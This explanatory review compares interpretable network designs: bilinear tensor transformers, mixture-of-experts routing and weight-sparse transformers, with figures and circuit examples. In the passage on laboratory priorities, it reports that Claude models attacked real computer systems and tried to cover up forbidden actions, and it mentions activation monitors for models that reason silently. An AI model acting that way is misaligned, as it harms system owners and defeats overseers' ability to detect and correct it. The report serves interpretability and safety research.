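Riggs started from an older version of modded-nanoGPT, a public codebase for training GPT-2-style models, and trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Riggs measured how much training each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| MLP | Attention | Data needed to reach the target |
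|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Softmax | Baseline |
| Bilinear | Softmax | About the same |
| SwiGLU | Bilinear | Slightly more |
| Bilinear | Bilinear | About 4% more |

Nearly all of the cost came from attention. Removing Swish from the MLPs made almost no difference.

In earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small, the tensor variants were "much worse" than the standard ones. Riggs does not believe that the smaller gap at the larger size means tensor transformers catch up as they grow, and suspects instead that the codebase's settings were overfitted to softmax attention at the smaller size. Nobody has tested this explanation, which would require a wider search over settings at both sizes.

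Allowing for this and other problems, Riggs estimates that the tensor variant of attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. That range is a personal judgement, not a statistical interval. The experiment used one model for each pairing, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary between runs.

### What could move the figure

The comparison's largest omission is speed. The softmax models ran much faster because they used an optimised GPU routine, and Riggs had no equivalent for bilinear attention. The comparison therefore assumes that both kinds of model take the same time per step, so the 4% figure measures data rather than time or money. This assumption could be unfair to bilinear attention on long texts, where its shortcut may make it faster. On short texts it probably favours bilinear attention, since a head that computes its weights directly must compute two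 sets of scores instead of one.

The models with bilinear attention also had about 10% more parameters, because of the second set of queries and keys. Extra parameters usually lower the loss, so at equal size the penalty would probably exceed 4%. As a fairer baseline, Riggs tried differential attention, which also uses two sets of queries and keys because it subtracts one softmax pattern from another. Differential attention reportedly saves about 38% of parameters or 36% of training tokens, but in this setup it did about 100% worse than expected of a competitive baseline. The cause could have been the settings, the scale or a bug. Since a reportedly better method failed so badly in this setup, the setup is unreliable for measuring small differences between kinds of attention.

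The models also were not made entirely of products, because they normalised their queries and keys, an operation outside the polynomial framework. Riggs accepts that a small part of each model is not a tensor network. The penalty for removing that part is unknown. The penalty at larger sizes is also unknown, because there was no scaling study and all the experiments together used only about $500 of computing time.

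Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues nevertheless write that bilinear transformers perform comparably to standard ones on language tasks. Of the four works they cite for this, only one, a post by their coauthor Riggs, reports training language models with bilinear attention. The other three concern bilinear layers, including those in χ-nets, which were about two points less accurate than ReLU networks on house numbers. "Comparably" is a fair description of the evidence on MLPs but only a reasonable guess for attention.

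### Older evidence on the MLP

The evidence on MLPs starts with Shazeer's 2020 comparison of gated layers, which included a bilinear layer. The models were encoder-decoder transformers with softmax attention, trained to fill in missing spans of text. All had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation.

| MLP | Log-perplexity after 65,536 steps | After 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
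| ReLU, no gate | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| Sigmoid gate (GLU) | 1.982 | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| ReLU gate (ReGLU) | 1.953 | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | 1.942 | 1.633 |

The bilinear layer achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over the ReLU layer in both the short and long runs. Most of the benefit of gating in this experiment therefore came from the product, and the rest came from the activation function. However, the layer with a sigmoid gate did worse than the one with no activation function.

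Shazeer repeated the short runs four times. The bilinear layer and SwiGLU differed by 0.016, with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.010, so the gap is probably real but small. The gap was harder to see after fine-tuning. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, SwiGLU averaged 74.56 and the bilinear model 73.81. On SQuAD, which tests question answering, the bilinear model gave exactly the right answer more often than any other variant. Shazeer called these results noisy.

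Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison on a six-layer model of about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.332 with ReGLU and 1.321 with SwiGLU. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337, 1.337 and 1.336. Pearce and colleagues say that the pattern held at every size they tried, and conclude that bilinear layers have little disadvantage if data is plentiful.

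The tie on training time may not last. The bilinear model completed more steps in the same time, although Swish adds very little arithmetic. Each neuron in this model takes about 1,500 multiplications for its three sets of weights, and Swish only applies one more function to one number. Much of the delay from Swish probably came from moving data in and out of memory for a separate operation, and Pearce and colleagues note that merging the operations could change the result. The 6% difference in data does not depend on how the software runs these operations.

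Converting an existing model to use only products may mean training it again. Tarasov and colleagues say that Llama 3 8B would need pre-training from scratch if an analyst replaced all 32 of its gated MLPs, even though the number of parameters would stay the same. The conversion of TinyLlama to bilinear MLPs suggests that replacing the MLPs doesn't require this much training. However, that conversion kept softmax attention, and replacing attention is the more expensive half of the change.

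### Whether the models are worth the price

Riggs doubts that any leading laboratory would deploy tensor transformers if they scaled, say, 50% worse than ordinary models. Riggs instead proposes small tensor networks, either trained directly or distilled from larger models, for single tasks that require reliability. Driving a car is such a task, whereas writing mathematical proofs is not, because a checker catches the mistakes. Riggs hopes that a market for reliable systems would draw investment away from unreliable general ones.

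*Black Boxes for Low-Stakes, Interpretable AI for High-Stakes* (2026) argues that models ten times less efficient than today's would still support a multi-billion-dollar industry if people could understand them completely. A company looking for biological markers of dementia, for example, could train its model for ten times as long. Medical imaging networks typically have only 10 to 150 million parameters, so training would be affordable even if it cost ten times as much.

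On these terms a penalty of 4%, or even 15%, hardly matters, but people must be able to understand the models completely, and nobody has achieved that. Riggs has since acknowledged being unable to interpret even a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, and so being unable to offer such models as a safe alternative yet. Work on a language task and on some toy algorithms was also proving very hard.

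Bilinear attention multiplies the degree of the polynomial by five and a bilinear MLP doubles it, so each pair of layers multiplies it by ten. With 12 pairs, as in GPT-2 small, the degree can reach a trillion. Replying to a comment about unpublished work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Riggs says that its researchers seem to have split ordinary networks into terms of different orders and found that the number of terms grew exponentially. The same approach would fail on tensor transformers. Methods that keep only the most important directions in each layer avoid listing all the terms, but they leave those directions densely connected from one layer to the next.

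The measured penalty also reflects only the architecture. Riggs expects that training a tensor network to be easy to interpret would reduce its capability further, but nobody has measured by how much. With four or five people working full time on such networks, Riggs would have them focus on interpreting the models first and scale them up when there are more researchers.

A more modest argument for tensor transformers is that they are useful test beds. Researchers who develop theories of how networks learn often work on small models, so a few per cent more training matters little to them. If a method fails on a network whose every layer has an exact algebraic description, it is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. The bilinear layer is also closer to current practice than the ReLU layer used in many toy models, since bilinear neurons, like SwiGLU neurons, can add or subtract their output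 direction. The argument seems to me stronger for bilinear MLPs than for bilinear attention, whose patterns differ more from those of softmax attention.

Laboratories with deployed models have been moving the other way. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research describing models' cognition at other levels of abstraction.

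Lindsey gives practical reasons. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less, and the team wants monitors that inspect internal activations. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. A new architecture would help with these problems only if a developer trained its main models that way. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) a similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly.

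These decisions are stronger evidence about what the laboratories need soon than about whether complete explanations are possible. Neither team based its decision on a failed attempt to interpret a tensor transformer. However, the decisions make it less likely that a large developer will fund the scaling study that Riggs's experiment lacks.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, questions the need for a special architecture and argues that most neurons are already understandable in ordinary models with up to trillions of parameters. The essay's main example is InceptionV1, an older image classifier whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. After architectural improvements that researchers had devised to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, with no change in the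 model's size or training data.

If that holds for language models, an analyst could start from the neurons of an existing model with no training penalty. But the example also shows that a change of architecture can make a network much easier to read without making it worse at its task, and Riggs hopes products will do the same. An analyst who knows what each neuron responds to must also still work out how a gate and a signal combine, which can be done exactly in a bilinear layer.

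## Expert routing and sparse weights as alternative designs

The exact algebraic description of a tensor transformer still involves nearly all of its weights. Two other designs keep ordinary activation functions and softmax attention but give an analyst less of the network to read. Mixture-of-experts models run only a few blocks for each token. Weight-sparse transformers are trained with most of their weights set to zero, which leaves very few connections.

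### Routing as a gate on a whole block

The router in a mixture-of-experts layer keeps its k highest scores and turns them into weights with a softmax. If fₑ(x) is the output of expert e, the layer computes

output = Σₑ αₑ fₑ(x)

where the weight αₑ is zero for every expert outside the top k.

Expert routing is gating on a larger scale. A gated neuron's gate multiplies a very small linear map, which reads one direction and writes another. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2025) likewise shows that the gate and signal of a gated MLP can be read as a mixture of very simple linear experts. A router instead multiplies each whole MLP by a weight, and most of these weights are exactly zero.

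Suppose a layer has three experts and keeps two. Their scores are 2, 1 and 0, and their outputs along some direction are 4, −2 and 10.

| Change to the scores | Weights of A, B and C | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73, 0.27, 0 | 2.39 |
| B rises from 1 to 1.1 | 0.71, 0.29, 0 | 2.27 |
| C rises from 0 to 0.9 | 0.73, 0.27, 0 | 2.39 |
| C rises from 0 to 1.1 | 0.71, 0, 0.29 | 5.73 |

A small change in B's score changes the output smoothly, as in any product. C's score has no effect until it exceeds B's, and then the output more than doubles. A gradient-based method such as attribution patching would therefore attribute no effect to C's score, even if the router selected C on the second prompt.

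The effect of removing an expert also depends on how the analyst removes it. Setting B's output to zero gives a combined output of 2.92. If the analyst lowers B's score until the router drops it, the router selects C instead, and the combined output becomes 4.72. Softmax attention compensates in a similar way when an analyst removes a score.

For one token, an analyst can record which experts ran and treat that choice as fixed. Listing every possible choice is much harder. The larger gpt-oss model selects four of 128 experts in each layer, which gives about 10.7 million possible sets per layer. Even with the set fixed, the layer still multiplies router weight, gate and signal together.

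### Tens of thousands of experts in place of one MLP

Oldfield and colleagues use routing to replace a trained MLP. Their layer, the Mixture of Decoders, has 21,490 experts for GPT-2 small and 86,015 for Llama-3.2-3B. Giving each expert its own output matrix would take about 51 billion numbers in GPT-2 small. Instead, all the experts share one output matrix D, and expert n has only a vector cₙ that rescales the entries of D's output:

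output = Σₙ aₙ (cₙ ⊙ Dh) = (Σₙ aₙ cₙ) ⊙ Dh

Here h is the layer's hidden vector and aₙ is the router's coefficient for expert n. With this factorisation, the output side needs only about 19 million numbers.

For a given h, the output is the sum of the active experts' contributions. Suppose Dh is (4, 3) and two experts are active, with coefficients 2 and 1 and vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). They contribute (8, 3) and (2, 3), so the output is (10, 6).

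With K active features, a transcoder can only produce outputs in a K-dimensional space (apart from a constant). Each expert in a Mixture of Decoders is a linear map with the same rank as D, as long as cₙ contains no zeros, so a few active experts can still produce a wide range of outputs. In GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Llama-3.2-3B, Mixtures of Decoders preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did at every level of sparsity tested. Their reconstruction errors were up to ten times smaller.

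Oldfield and colleagues tested the experts' interpretability in two ways. They first measured how well single experts could detect known concepts, such as the category of a news article. They then amplified each of 100 experts while the model generated text, and used two language models to judge whether the texts shared a theme and remained fluent. The experts did about as well as transcoder features on both tests, so the gain over transcoders is in accuracy.

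The design that achieves this accuracy makes circuit analysis harder. A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, so its edges have fixed weights, whereas an expert writes cₙ ⊙ Dh, whose direction changes with h. A label for the expert describes when it is active, but a circuit that runs through it still passes through the dense hidden layer, including any products of gates and signals. Keeping the original kind of hidden layer probably explains part of the improvement, since the new layers were much less accurate with ReLU hidden units than with GELU or gated ones.

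### Training models with interpretable experts

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) builds on the equivalence between a mixture-of-experts layer and one wide MLP. The MLP's hidden vector concatenates the neurons of all the experts, each multiplied by its expert's router weight. When two of eight experts are active, at least three quarters of the entries are zero.

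The MoE-X model makes this vector sparser in two ways. The experts use ReLU, which sets many of their activations to zero. The router estimates what share of each expert's neurons will be active and picks the experts with the smallest share.

Yang and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, which let them compare the neurons with the known state of the board. "Coverage" measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and "reconstruction" measures how well the neurons together recover the board. All the models used the same number of parameters per token.

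| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MLP with GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Gated MLP (GEGLU) | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Ordinary routing accounts for nearly all the improvement in coverage. The new router contributes little. Adding it alone raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.740, while adding ReLU to the experts raised it to 0.829. Monet, an earlier design meant to give each expert a single meaning, did worse than the standard MLP. The chess version of MoE-X started from the weights of a trained dense model, so its result doesn't show what the design learns from scratch.

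The gated MLP had the lowest loss and the lowest coverage. This is some evidence that gating makes single neurons harder to interpret, at least in a test that uses each neuron as a simple detector. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence against earlier claims about bilinear layers, but those claims concern eigenvectors computed from the weights of layers without an activation function, and the chess test examined neither such eigenvectors nor such layers.

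Yang and colleagues tested MoE-X on ordinary text by having a language model describe neurons and then predict from the descriptions which passages would activate them. The small version of MoE-X scored about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, and the medium version scored higher. MoE-X also predicted text better than GPT-2 small, but it used 180 million parameters per token, compared with 124 million for GPT-2 small.

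In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained from scratch a model that also restricts where experts write. Each layer has 768 experts, each a SwiGLU network with eight neurons. An expert reads the whole residual stream but writes to only one of its 768 entries. The router selects 38 experts per token, no two of which can write to the same entry.

A language model described each entry of the layers' outputs from text where the entry was strongly active, then scored the description on new text. After a correction for descriptions vague enough to fit other entries, the scores were 0.523 for the new design, 0.489 for a sparse autoencoder trained on a dense model, 0.375 for the dense model itself, and 0.268 for an ordinary mixture of experts.

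Mankash and colleagues measured the low score for the ordinary mixture of experts at the output, where the contributions of 38 experts overlap. The chess study and *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examined neurons inside the experts, which may be why their results seem to conflict with that score. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that one neuron inside an expert often detects a concept nearly as well as a larger group does, while single neurons in dense models detect concepts poorly.

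Results on an artificial task with 32 hidden causes support this explanation. Only the new design kept information about different causes largely in separate entries, even though the ordinary router selected experts by cause about equally well.

Keeping the outputs apart removed most of the improvement that routing normally gives. After 10 billion tokens, the loss was 2.452 for the dense model, 2.417 for the new design and 2.22 for the ordinary mixture of experts. The new design kept only about 15% of the ordinary mixture's improvement over the dense model, although the ordinary mixture had a third more parameters and used 3% more computation per token.

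Mankash and colleagues also tested directly whether the entries affect predictions, though only on one pair of prompts. The model completes "A right angle is 90" with "degrees" and "A rectangle has four" with "sides". When they added the seven largest positive values from the first prompt to the same entries during the second, the model's prediction for the second prompt changed to "degrees".

### Transformers with few connections

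In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually lowering the share of nonzero weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited nonzero activations to about one in four. With so few connections, a model has less opportunity to spread one concept over many neurons.

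They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. An algorithm learned which parts it could replace with their average values while the rest still performed the task. At equal loss on the training text, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models.

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

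1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies the value, whose sign determines the closing mark.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Attention still multiplies twice, but the query is almost constant. Replacing the query with a fixed number across all the training text raised the loss by only 0.000026 nats per token, so the attention score in this circuit is effectively a linear function of the key.

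Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a longer list should weaken the signal. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly. The full model did fail, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new error in the full model is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a small circuit's high score on its original task.

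The main disadvantage of sparse models is the amount of computation they need. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of the same ability, in both training and use. Riggs's tensor transformers, by comparison, needed about 4% more data. Sparse models are inefficient partly because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

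Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and the interpretability of its circuits. However, the researchers could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a year later, still describes this limit and the extra computation as unsolved problems. Researchers have made more progress on interpreting the small models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

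To apply the method to existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect.

### Small circuits can misrepresent the model

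Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits in two-layer models trained on simple stories, but found that the search for them can produce misleading results. One test used a nonsensical task, predicting "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task of predicting "she" or "he" needed about 10 nodes, so circuit size is somewhat informative, but a small circuit can perform a task the model never learned.

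Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In every example used to search for circuits, the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore find the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Many of the circuits followed the second rule, but the full model did not, since it answered correctly on 81% of prompts where both people had the same gender.

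Normalisation explains part of the problem. Deleting most of the network makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation multiplies the few remaining contributions by a larger factor. Weak contributions can then be enough to produce the right answer. When Drori held the normalisation factors at their original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same accuracy.

Drori replaced deleted activations with zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori suspects that using averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. The criticism also applies to the search rather than to sparse training. It weakens the 16-fold figure, which depends on the automatic search, more than it weakens the bracket circuit, whose predictions the researchers tested on the full model.

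### Combining the designs

| Design | What it simplifies | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Expert routing | Which parts are active | Switches between experts, and products within and around them |
| Sparse weights | Which parts connect | Activation functions and the products in attention |
| Bilinear layers | The function each layer computes | Dense connections, and high-degree polynomials in deep networks |

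These restrictions can in principle be combined, and the model of Mankash and colleagues combines two of them by limiting which experts run and where each one writes. Selection can also work on single neurons. *Sparse Transformer* keeps only eight of 8,192 neurons active in each MLP. On a test where chance is 0.5, descriptions of its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.667 for one with the same width. For 14 of 15 other prompts, a circuit of at most 50 of its neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability the full model gave its prediction.

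Gao and colleagues proposed weight-sparse mixture-of-experts models but did not train one. They suggest that routing would let a model have more nonzero weights without mixing its computations, because the model would use only some of the weights for each token. Routing could also make better use of the hardware.

Sparse weights would suit bilinear layers particularly well. If ℓ and r each had four nonzero entries, a bilinear neuron would compute at most 16 products of input entries, few enough to interpret without eigenvectors. Gao and colleagues used GELU in their MLPs, and Mankash and colleagues used SwiGLU, so neither tested this combination. Removing Swish reduced performance very little in the language models that Riggs trained, so almost all the performance lost in a sparse bilinear model would probably come from the sparsity.
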